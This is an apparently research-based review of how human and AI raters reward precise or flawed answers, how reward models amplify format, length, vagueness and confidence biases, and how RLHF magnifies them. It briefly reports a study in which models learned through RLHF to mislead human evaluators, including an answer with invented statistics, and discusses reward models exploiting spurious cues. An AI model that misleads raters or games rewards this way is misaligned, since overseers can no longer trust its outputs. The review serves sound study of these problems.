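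MultiPref allows a fairer comparison because experts and non-experts judged the same pairs. Experts chose the wordier answer about 66% of the time and non-experts about 69%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on simple rules of thumb, but the difference is small, and experts still preferred longer answers.

Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how Prolific's participants judged, and personal habits mattered more. Participants chose an overall winner between two models and also compared them on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and ethics. Among the 9,681 people who made at least two comparisons, a person who had once shown a particular pattern of judgments, such as preferring one model overall but trusting the other more, was on average 2.7 times as likely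 as chance to show it again.

Such open conflicts were fairly uncommon. In about 17% of votes, the participant preferred one model overall but rated the other higher on at least one of the four dimensions. In about 42%, nearly everything favoured the winner. Prolific's analysis of the ratings suggests that people largely form one overall impression and let it influence their other ratings, although good answers may also tend to be good in every way. A rater who works from an overall impression doesn't consciously trade accuracy for precision, so any trade-off would have to be inferred from many votes.

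### How many votes does an error lose?

Li and colleagues came closest to inferring it. They took about 5,200 votes from an early release of Chatbot Arena data, leaving out ties and conversations with more than one question. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, rated nearly all of the 29 properties and listed the errors in each answer as minor, moderate or severe, according to how much they affected its correctness. For each property, the researchers recorded +1 if the first answer did better, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. They then fitted

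P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉),

where each φ is one of these comparisons and each α is the weight that users gave to the property. The method, Bayesian logistic regression, starts from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero and moves it only as far as the votes justify.

Averaged over the different kinds of conversation, and with all else equal, users preferred the answer with fewer errors this often:

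| Type of error | Win rate of the answer with fewer | Weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49% | −0.04 |
| Moderate | 52% | 0.10 |
| Severe | 63% | 0.53 |

These figures come closest to measuring a trade-off weight in real preference labels, because the same equation includes errors, length and rich information. Suppose that users preferred the richer of two otherwise equal answers 57% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.28. If the richer answer also had more moderate errors, its advantage would fall by 0.10 to 0.18, and it would still win about 55% of the time. If the additional errors were severe instead, it would win only 44% of the time. On these numbers, users would accept moderate errors in return for more information but would usually reject severe ones.

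However, the equation adds up the properties separately, so extra information counts the same whether it is true or false. Most of the standards for weighing precision against error give a false detail no credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss interactions between properties. The method also has no property for grain. An error's severity also depends on the question. The wrong day in "10 March 1879" is a minor error in an essay about relativity but a severe one in reply to "What is Einstein's date of birth?"

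The error labels are imperfect too. The researchers excluded answers that GPT-4-Turbo flagged as ones it couldn't check reliably, and four of them reviewed a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it listed. Random mistakes in these labels would pull the win rates towards 50%, so the result for minor errors, which are presumably the hardest to identify, could understate how much users cared. GPT-4-Turbo gave severe errors more weight when it was the judge, with a win rate of 76%, but it was applying much the same standard it had used to label them.

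The votes are also old, and newer data suggests a stronger preference for accuracy. In the datasets that Findeis and colleagues studied, the answer that Gemini judged more factually correct won between 68% and 76% of the time. But Gemini's judgments of correctness matched the human reference labels only 64% of the time, and it tended to pick the same answer as longer and more confident. Some of the apparent reward for accuracy may therefore be a reward for length or confidence.

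Even a perfectly measured weight wouldn't show whether users missed errors or noticed and forgave them. If users rejected every answer in which they noticed a severe error and otherwise chose at random, a win rate of 63% would mean that they noticed only about 26% of the severe errors. They could also have noticed every one and often preferred the flawed answer anyway, as most people did with the narrow United Nations estimate. To distinguish between these explanations, some researchers plant errors in answers and test whether raters find them.

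## How often do raters notice that a precise answer is wrong?

Crowd workers probably miss most of the factual errors in fluent AI answers, and even experts miss many of the errors that researchers plant. Missed errors favor precise answers in the ratings, because precise answers are wrong more often than coarse ones. A rater who doesn't notice that a date is wrong has no reason to prefer an answer that gives only the year, however much they care about accuracy.

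### When a missed error counts as a correct answer

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater recognises as wrong. It affects which answer raters favour in the earlier example, where a speaker is 40% sure of a full birth date and 90% sure of the year. A correct date is worth 1, a correct year 0.54 and a wrong answer −1. A rater who always knew the truth would favour the year.

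Now suppose the rater notices only a share v of the errors and gives full credit to any answer in which they notice none. The date is wrong 60% of the time, and each error the rater catches lowers its score by 2, from 1 to −1. The year is wrong 10% of the time, and each catch lowers its score by 1.54. The average scores are

full date: 1 − 1.2v

year only: 0.54 − 0.15v.

The full date scores higher whenever v is below about 44%. At 25%, for example, the full date scores 0.70 and the year scores 0.50. This rater has the right trade-off weight and would choose well if they knew the truth, but they still reward guessing.

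The 44% threshold depends on how bad the rater thinks errors are. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 instead of 1, the full date wins only when v is below 18%. With no penalty, it wins when v is below 84%. The formulas also assume that raters notice wrong years and wrong days equally often. Wrong years are probably easier to spot, but this makes little difference. Even if raters caught every wrong year, the full date would still win as long as they caught fewer than 41% of the dates in which only the day or month was wrong.

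Preference labels favour the date even more because they record only which answer won, not by how much. The date beats the year by 0.46 when it is right and loses by 1.54 when only the date is wrong, but each case produces one label. If the rater picks at random after noticing that both answers are wrong, the year wins 0.55v of the comparisons, which is less than half unless the rater catches more than 91% of errors.

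A warier rater would allow for errors they had missed. Suppose this rater knows how often the speaker is right, normally catches 44% of errors, and finds none in either answer. The chance that the full date is right rises only from 40% to 54%, so the year is still the better choice. The date would be the better choice only if the rater normally caught more than about 76% of errors. But raters seldom know how often a model guesses, and people tend to take precision as a sign of knowledge.

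### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, checked model outputs for errors more carefully than crowd workers did, then compared the two sets of errors. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to change the tone. These included instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic.

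The crowd workers checked each answer for factual errors and six other faults. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and since the median worker made more than £13 an hour, a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. After leaving out answers that refused the request, the results were:

| Tone | Crowd workers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | First figure as a share of the second |
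|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column would be the detection rate if crowd workers had marked only real errors. They probably marked some correct answers as errors too, so the true rates are likely to be lower. For ordinary and assertive answers, they are well below the 44% in the birth-date example.

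The crowd workers marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Some of those marks may therefore reflect suspicion of the cautious tone. Another check also suggests that general impressions affected the marks. The crowd workers marked an answer as factually wrong more often when it answered a different request, even though an irrelevant answer can still be true.

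The careful checks covered 300 answers in five styles, or about 60 per style, so the percentages are uncertain. The experiment also varied the answers' tone rather than their precision. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. Still, a confident tone would presumably also help an answer with a wrong date, because it would give the rater no reason to check.

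People may be relying on the wrong clues to spot errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had come across false statements by language models said they recognised them mainly by poor content quality. That clue wouldn't help them spot a false date in an otherwise good answer.

### A hundred words with errors or fifty without

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how errors affect people's choices. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, number of factual errors and quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

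The crowd workers were 377 people in the United States, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before choosing. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well educated but not specialists in the topics. They spent about two minutes on each comparison. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and these convert into win rates in which a tie counts as half a win:

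| Comparison | Crowd workers chose the correct answer | Experts chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct v. one minor error, both about 100 words | 52% | 54% |
| Correct v. about three minor errors, both about 100 words | 58% | 69% |
| Correct v. several major errors, both about 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct in 50 words v. one minor error in 100 | 35% | 35% |
| Correct in 50 words v. about three minor errors in 100 | 41% | 51% |
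| Correct in 50 words v. several major errors in 100 | 42% | 69% |

Crowd workers preferred the longer answer even when it contained several major errors, whereas experts preferred it only when the errors were few and minor. The expert figures are less certain because they come from 200 comparisons, compared with more than 5,000 for the crowd workers.

Crowd workers seem to have mostly missed the errors, rather than noticing them and deciding that length mattered more. When Wu and Aji had them rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, they gave short answers with major errors a rating of 955 and short correct answers 963, which is almost a tie. Experts seem to have noticed some minor errors and forgiven them. They chose the correct answer over one with a single minor error about 63% of the time when asked about accuracy, compared with 54% when they judged the answers as a whole.

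A short answer can be very precise, so length doesn't measure precision. But some of the flawed answers were also more specific than the correct ones. In the example about stress, the correct answer recommends regular exercise and enough sleep, while the one with minor errors recommends tennis, a marathon and ten hours of sleep. Raters who preferred the second answer might have liked its detail, but the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the errors.

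### What experts catch

Later studies have tested people with more expertise or better access to the evidence. *EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to measuring detection directly. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. Judging a video differs from checking a date, but if the pattern holds for facts, raters will be worst at catching the small errors that precise answers often contain.

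In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists on long research reports written by AI. Each specialist chose topics they had published on, then checked claims from the resulting reports. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew their full pay depended on passing such tests. They judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

Four in five test claims were false. If marking a false claim as either contradicted or inconclusive counted as correct, the specialists must have caught between 51% and 76% of the false claims, depending on how many true ones they judged correctly. That range is above the 44% threshold but may be below the 76% at which a wary rater could trust a date that had passed a check. The planted errors included misattributed sources and reversed causes, which may be harder to find than a wrong birth date.

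People can miss wrong answers even when they have the source. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge whether a model had chosen the right one of two answers to a question about a long passage. The readers could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct judgment. In two comparisons, they rejected 59% and 53% of the wrong answers, while guessing would have rejected half.

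Those answers came from a model before RLHF. The same readers rejected only 35% and 30% of its wrong answers after RLHF. One of the wrong answers after RLHF included invented economic statistics, which a reader cited as a reason to agree. Ten student programmers, who had ten minutes to test each program, did better, rejecting 70% of the faulty programs before RLHF and 52% afterwards.

Annotators can also overlook errors when checking a summary against the original text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had passed as consistent with their sources, and found errors in 128 of them. A language model suggested possible errors for the researchers to check.

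### Time, money and search results

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 crowd workers check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The workers could search the web, spent an average of about 2.4 minutes per sentence, and judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. That figure doesn't show how often they caught errors, because a worker who accepted every sentence would also score well if most of them were true. The task was also easier than choosing between two long answers, because the workers already knew which sentence to check.

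In a later round, when workers from the same pool had more practice, their accuracy rose to 82.7%. Bonus pay seemed to help less. On a harder set of 280 sentences, Jain and colleagues offered some workers double pay if they got at least 80% right. Those workers were 68.9% accurate, compared with 67.3% for those without the bonus, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus may have helped with the sentences that an AI fact-checker got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

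Extra reading time didn't reliably help either. Workers who saw the AI fact-checker's search results took longest over each sentence but were right only 68.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.3% when the AI also picked out relevant quotations from the web pages, probably because these showed workers where to look. Neither this study nor Wen and colleagues' gave people different time limits for the same task, so neither shows how many more errors raters would catch with, say, ten minutes instead of three.

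Showing workers the AI's verdict was riskier. Workers who saw the verdict with the reasoning and quotations were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for workers without help, but they did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. Once workers had more practice, even the quotations stopped making a difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

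Other studies found larger benefits. In the study by Huang and colleagues, AI agents challenged the existing labels and specialists weighed the evidence on each side. After four rounds, the specialists reached 90.9% accuracy on the test claims, though some of the improvement may have come from looking at the claims again. In *CANDY* (2025), people judged 58% to 73% of older Chinese misinformation claims correctly on their own, depending on their education, and 79% to 85% with help from GPT-4o.

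Tools like these could lead raters to favour coarse answers more often by exposing wrong details in precise ones. But if raters mostly adopt the AI's verdicts, they will also adopt its mistakes, and a false date that the AI accepts will seem to have been checked.

### Raters who notice too much

Raters who catch more errors may not give better labels, because they can also punish small errors too heavily. Suppose one answer makes ten precise claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and another makes the same points less precisely, each with a 99% chance. If the errors are independent, the precise answer has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 10% for the less precise answer. An expert who rejects any answer with an error will often reject the precise one, even though an average of 9.5 of its ten claims are correct.

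The experts in Wu and Aji's study chose an answer with one minor error almost as often as a correct one of the same length, and usually preferred it to a correct answer half as long. When the longer answer had about three minor errors, they chose it roughly as often as the short correct one. Whether they penalized errors too harshly depends on how much the wrong names and numbers would matter to the reader, but they were far from rejecting every flawed answer. Li and colleagues similarly found that minor errors had almost no effect on Chatbot Arena votes.

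Specialists might be stricter about their own subjects. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports difficulty getting expert annotators to agree, and a key improvement came from asking them to focus on major errors and omissions. This suggests that the experts disagreed partly about which small faults to count, but it doesn't show that they had been too strict.

Experts and crowd workers sometimes reward different answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 2,885 MultiPref comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different labels in 23.6% of cases and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. But across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed about half the time, and Jha didn't test whether factual errors explained any of the differences. Hiring experts would therefore change many individual labels, but not necessarily in favour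 of coarse answers.

Raters can also mark down a precise answer by rejecting details that are true. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 passages that human annotators had marked as faulty and judged only 45.3% of the marks fully correct. A precise answer gives raters more details to wrongly reject. In the birth-date example, if raters rejected 10% of true dates but never a true year, the full date would score higher only when they caught fewer than 36% of errors, compared with 44% if they rejected no true dates. The crowd workers who checked ordinary answers for Hosking and colleagues probably caught fewer than 36%, so they would still have favoured the full date.

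## What do reward models learn from these labels?

A reward model learns to predict which answer raters chose, including the choices they made because they missed an error. Reward models often rely on easily recognised features, such as bold text, length and stated confidence, and can reward these features far more consistently than raters do. In the main experiment on vague padding, reward models scored the padded answer higher more than half the time, while people usually chose the specific one. The experiments varied format, confidence or breadth, and none compared a coarse answer such as "1879" with a full date.

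### From 58% to 95%

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted how often certain features appeared in the winning and losing answers of a public collection of 700,000 comparisons, whose labels came from both people and AI models. They also tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection, using 200 pairs of answers for each feature. The two answers in each pair were identical except that only one had the feature.

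| Feature | Answers with the feature won in the labels | Reward model chose the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 58% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 58% | 68.5% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 45% | 15% |

The reward model's preferences ran in the same direction as the labels on all six features, and were stronger each time. The label figures slightly understate the raters' preferences because, when both answers contain a list, one wins and one loses, which pulls the rate towards 50%.

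The gap can arise even if the reward model gives bold text no more weight than the raters did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 58% win rate corresponds to a lead of ln(58/42), or about 0.32. If two answers differ only in bold text, the bold one gets that small lead every time, so it scores higher in 100% of pairs, even though raters would choose the plain answer about 42% of the time. A developer who looks only at which answer scores higher will miss how mild the preference is.

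### Rewarding a tone that no rater cared about

A feature can earn a reward without influencing a single rater, if it tends to appear in answers that raters like for another reason. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, that raters choose it 80% of the time, and that they don't care about tone. Suppose also that the better answer is the more confident one in 70% of pairs. The more confident answer then wins

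0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

of the comparisons. A reward model that could tell which answer was better would give it a lead of ln(80/20), or about 1.39, and ignore tone. If the reward model can recognise tone but not quality, it will predict the labels best by giving the confident answer a lead of ln(62/38), or about 0.49.

Real reward models probably fall in between. Tone can be a useful clue to whether an answer is right, since Zhou and colleagues found that models' confident answers were right more often than their hedged ones. But tone can't help when two answers make the same claim, and this reward model would still prefer the confident one. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as reward models exploiting spurious correlations in their training data, for example by favouring length or style over quality.

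A reward model could overvalue exact dates because of the same confusion. If answers that give a full date also tend to be longer and better organised, the model may learn to reward the date when raters preferred those other qualities. It may have learned the correct birth date of a famous person like Einstein in pretraining. It is much less likely to have learned Mark Bils's, so its score for that answer would depend mostly on how the answer looks.

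### A hundred pairs can be enough

A feature can also be very rare in the labels and still have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues assembled up to 71,600 comparisons, leaving out any that contained the format they wanted to study. They then mixed in a few pairs of answers that were identical except for bold text or a list, always with the formatted answer as the winner. Reward models trained on these mixtures chose the formatted version of an answer this often:

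| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

Adding at most about 100 pairs, the smallest amount tested, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. These pairs had a large effect because only the list could explain why one answer won, lists won in every added pair, and no other comparison in the data suggested that lists were bad. The experiment therefore shows how a reward model responds to a rare but perfectly consistent pattern, whereas ordinary labels are more likely to contain patterns that are common but weak.

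In the first row, the reward model slightly favoured bold text although none of its training comparisons contained any, perhaps because the language model it was built from already had that tendency. The 57.5% result comes from only 200 test pairs, so it is not far outside what chance could produce. Still, developers can't assume that a reward model will be neutral about grain just because their labels include no pairs that differ in grain.

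### Broad answers against specific ones

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vague padding directly, along with length, list-like structure, jargon and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

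For vagueness, GPT-4o had to write two rewrites of roughly the same length. One was a broad overview that touched on many aspects of the topic without much detail, and the other covered the most relevant aspect in depth. All 100 questions were about language technology research. People had written 78 of them for an existing dataset, and the researchers generated the other 22. One question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer discusses particular kinds of model and their strengths, while the vague one has headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges".

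Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models and the choices of three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward models ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained all four on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons.

| Feature | Reward models chose the answer with more of it | People chose the answer with more of it |
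|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Roughly 10% to 20% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The human figure for vagueness is an estimate, calculated from the average gap between reward models and people across the five features. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in just over half of the vagueness pairs. If they had picked the vague answer at random 61% of the time, they would have disagreed in about 58% of pairs, so their scores predicted people's preferences only a little better than random picks at that rate.

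Across all five features, the reward models went against the majority in 39.4% of cases. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was larger for length, at −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

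Three of the researchers made the human judgments on vagueness, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They agreed fairly well, and were unanimous on 56 of the 98 pairs with a clear majority. The crowd workers who judged length were unanimous on only 14 of 89. But the three researchers knew the study's purpose and could probably recognise a padded answer easily. They had also picked scientific questions because they call for detail. A student new to the field might well have preferred an overview to a detailed answer.

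The experiment also compares breadth with depth, which differs somewhat from comparing coarse answers with fine ones. A finer answer keeps everything in the coarse one and adds to it, as "14 March 1879" does with "1879". The specific answers in this study dropped most of the aspects that the vague ones mentioned, so a reader who chose the vague answer lost detail but got more aspects covered.

### Where did the preference for padding come from?

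Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models magnify slight patterns in their training labels. In 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons, they found that structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time. Their suggestion is plausible for structure and jargon.

It is harder to apply to vagueness and length. The correlation between each of these traits and preference was about the same in the training labels as among the people in the experiment, who tended to reject vague and long answers. Training on the labels apparently didn't make the reward models score padded answers higher, at least not directly.

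The reward models' preference for vague answers may be partly a preference for lists. The vague answer about clarification questions is a bulleted list with headings, while the specific one is ordinary prose. The researchers asked for answers of similar length but didn't control their format, and these models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time. If many of the vague answers were lists, the models could have chosen them for their format alone. The people in the experiment liked structure just as much, but they could presumably tell when a neat list had little content.

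Bharadwaj and colleagues also point out that vague claims are harder to refute, so raters may penalise them less. A rater who notices a wrong date can mark the answer down, but an answer saying Einstein was born "at a time of great change" gives no date to check. This favours vague answers only when raters notice errors, which they often don't.

It is also unclear whose preferences the Skywork labels represent. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat them as human choices but don't report how many came from people. Other public collections include many labels from AI models. For example, GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, from which Zhang and colleagues took their comparisons. If many of the Skywork labels also came from AI models, the reward models may have learned some of their biases from those models.

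### Teaching a reward model that padding loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' preference for vagueness by training them further on 1,000 comparisons in which the vague answer always lost. To make each comparison, they took a Skywork pair in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague, and kept the original winner.

The reward models' disagreement with the human majority on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, from just over half to a little under 30%. The 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 36 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The models chose the vague answer about 31% of the time, down from 61%. Their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, hardly changed.

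The same method cut disagreement on jargon by 17.1 points. It made little difference to disagreement on length. Disagreement on structure and sycophancy rose slightly, but chance could explain the increases. When 500 pairs each for vagueness, length and jargon were combined, disagreement on vagueness fell by 17.9 points and RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9%.

The mechanism is much the same as in the experiment with lists, but used in the opposite direction. One thousand pairs, little more than 1% of the Skywork collection, halved the rate at which the reward models chose padding. But GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both the training and the test, following the same instructions, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague.

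Penalizing all vague answers could also penalize honest answers that are imprecise. In the added pairs, the vague answer is a degraded version of an answer that had already lost, so it always deserves a low score. But "the 1870s" may be the best answer someone can give if they don't know the year. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired reward models gave lower scores to answers like this.

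Retraining a reward model to remove some biases can unintentionally change its other preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, none of them about format. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### The same answer with more confidence

Reward models also favour answers that claim more confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to the end of answers from RewardBench. They explained the 0-to-10 scale in the prompt, and used 7 to 10 as high ratings and 0 to 3 as low ones. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this rating, the models consistently scored the more confident copy higher.

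Preferring the version with a high confidence rating is right for a good answer, but the models also preferred it for answers that had lost their original comparison. When Leng and colleagues attached a low rating to the better answer and a high one to the worse, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without ratings. However, an answer can lose a comparison without being wrong. One of the rejected answers is a sensible account of how to clean a car, for which a confidence rating of 2 would be strange.

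Raters can't have taught the models this preference directly, because training data for reward models generally contains no such ratings, as Leng and colleagues note. The models must have generalised from something similar. They may have learned to reward confident wording, or to associate high ratings with good things.

Later reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on them. They also found that reward models were biased towards the styles of particular language models and sensitive to the order of the answers.

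Leng and colleagues' repair treats confidence as good or bad depending on the answer. They made four copies of each pair's answers, with a high and a low rating for both the winner and the loser, and trained the reward model further to minimise

−log σ(r(winner, high) − r(winner, low)) − log σ(r(loser, low) − r(loser, high)).

The first term trains the model to score the winning answer higher when it comes with a high confidence rating, and the second trains it to score the losing answer higher when it comes with a low one. After this training, the model scored losing answers higher when their confidence ratings were low, and it ranked answers without ratings about as well as before. The same approach wouldn't automatically work for precision, because an answer can win even when some of its details are false.

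### Assertive and empty

At first sight, it seems odd that reward models would favour both confidence and vagueness. But an answer can have either without the other:

| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Exercise reduces visceral fat." | "Exercise probably reduces visceral fat." |
| Vague | "Exercise supports health and well-being." | "Exercise may support health in various ways." |

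Leng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to comparing the two columns, though it used numbers instead of words. Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment compares the two rows. The two results could both hold, and reward models would then score the assertive, vague answer highest. That answer sounds confident, can cover many points and contains no claim that a rater could easily refute.

Nobody in these studies scored all four kinds of answer, so this remains a guess. The two findings may also have the same cause. Broad claims are safer to make, so GPT-4o may have hedged them less, and the vague answers may have won because they sounded more confident. But vague writing is full of words like "may" and "various", which could have made raters less likely to choose those answers. Someone could check by counting the hedges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs.

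We can't infer from either finding how a reward model would score an answer that is simply less precise. "1879" is as assertive as "14 March 1879", and it lacks the breadth that might make padding attractive. A reward model that gives higher scores to answers that cover more would, if anything, score the full date higher.

### When a language model is the rater

Developers who use LLM judges avoid some of the noise in human labels but take on the judges' own preferences. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared the preferences of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with people's preferences on 27,734 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. They used the method that Movva and colleagues had applied to human labels to find differences between the paired answers.

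One of the 18 differences with a reliable description contrasts concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes with flexibility and openness to uncertainty. When length was held constant, all three judges favoured the concrete side, while people leaned towards flexibility and uncertainty.

This finding may not apply to factual precision. A judge that prefers a concrete plan for changing careers won't necessarily prefer an exact birth date. The description also combines concreteness with tradition, and "uncertainty" may refer to accepting an unpredictable future rather than admitting that an answer could be wrong. Wedgwood and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the remaining ones invited opinions, advice or creative writing.

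For the same reason, the result doesn't contradict the finding that reward models favour padding. That experiment tested different models on research questions, where they chose between an answer that covered many aspects and one that explained a single aspect. The two studies suggest that automated raters depart from human preferences in ways that vary with the model and the material. They don't support a general claim that AI raters reward or penalise precision.

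The three judges agreed with people on about 70% of the pairs but with one another on about 82%. If they disagreed with people independently of one another, any two judges would agree on only about 58% of the pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). They must therefore disagree with people on many of the same pairs. A developer who replaces one judge with a panel of all three will keep much of whatever bias they share.

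Agreement of 70% is close to the rate between two of OpenAI's contractors, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In some of the pairs where all three judges disagreed with a person, most other people may have sided with the judges. The concern is differences in a consistent direction, like the one over concreteness, because collecting more labels from the same judges won't remove them.

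Consistent judges can also pass on a stronger preference than people would. Suppose that two answers differ in only one feature and that people choose the answer with it 55% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels should score that answer about 0.20 higher than the other. If a judge chooses it 90% of the time, the gap should be about 2.20, or 11 times as large. Reward models also tend to exaggerate preferences themselves, which adds to the judge's exaggeration.

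Zhang and colleagues' counts suggest that this may already happen with format. Answers containing bold text won about 63% of the time in human votes on Chatbot Arena, and about 72% in a large set of comparisons judged by GPT-4. They won only about 55% of the time in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately and the average decided the winner. The comparison is rough because the datasets contain different answers, but asking a judge about particular qualities may reduce the influence of appearance.

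The labels also depend on which model is the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down answers that took a personal stance without mentioning an AI's limitations, while people and the other two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, tended to favor them. Claude also chose the second answer 61% of the time, although the order was random.

The judge and humans disagreed most on questions about academic life and the law. On these questions, Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit votes only about 30% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. On the academic questions, GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal replies, while Reddit users tended to prefer concise, informal replies. A reward model trained on GPT-5.1's labels would often learn the opposite of what those users wanted.

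On factual questions, a judge could still do better than a hurried human rater. If it knows Einstein's birthday or can look it up, it can reject "10 March 1879" and choose "1879" instead. Without a search tool, it probably wouldn't know Mark Bils's birthday, so its choice between "22 March 1958" and "1958" would depend on the same cues of tone, length and detail that influence reward models.

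## How does this training change the precision of an assistant's answers?

In theory, RLHF can amplify a slight preference among raters. If 60% of them choose the more precise of two answers, the assistant could end up giving precise answers almost every time. The measured results are less clear. In several comparisons, models became more overconfident after preference training, and some current models often give an exact date when they reliably know only the year. But models would probably do this to some extent even if raters had no bias, because pretraining and many benchmarks also favour specific guesses.

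### From 60% to 58 to 1

With a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model, the best result that RLHF can reach is

odds after training = odds before training × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β),

where the odds compare how often the assistant gives answer 1 and answer 2, and r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. Suppose raters choose the full date over the year in 60% of otherwise similar pairs. The full date's reward is then higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 58, so an assistant that started out giving each answer half the time would give the full date more than 98% of the time.

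The multiplier is just the raters' own odds raised to the power of 1/β, which here means 1.5 to the power of 10. It grows quickly as the penalty weakens:

| Raters who choose the full date | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 |

A developer would need a few thousand labels to tell a 52% preference from chance, yet training on that preference with β at 0.1 more than doubles the odds of the preferred kind of answer. Collecting more labels doesn't remove a preference that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about raters who work under stress. Random effects tend to average out as a dataset grows, but a lasting shift in one direction can survive into the reward model.

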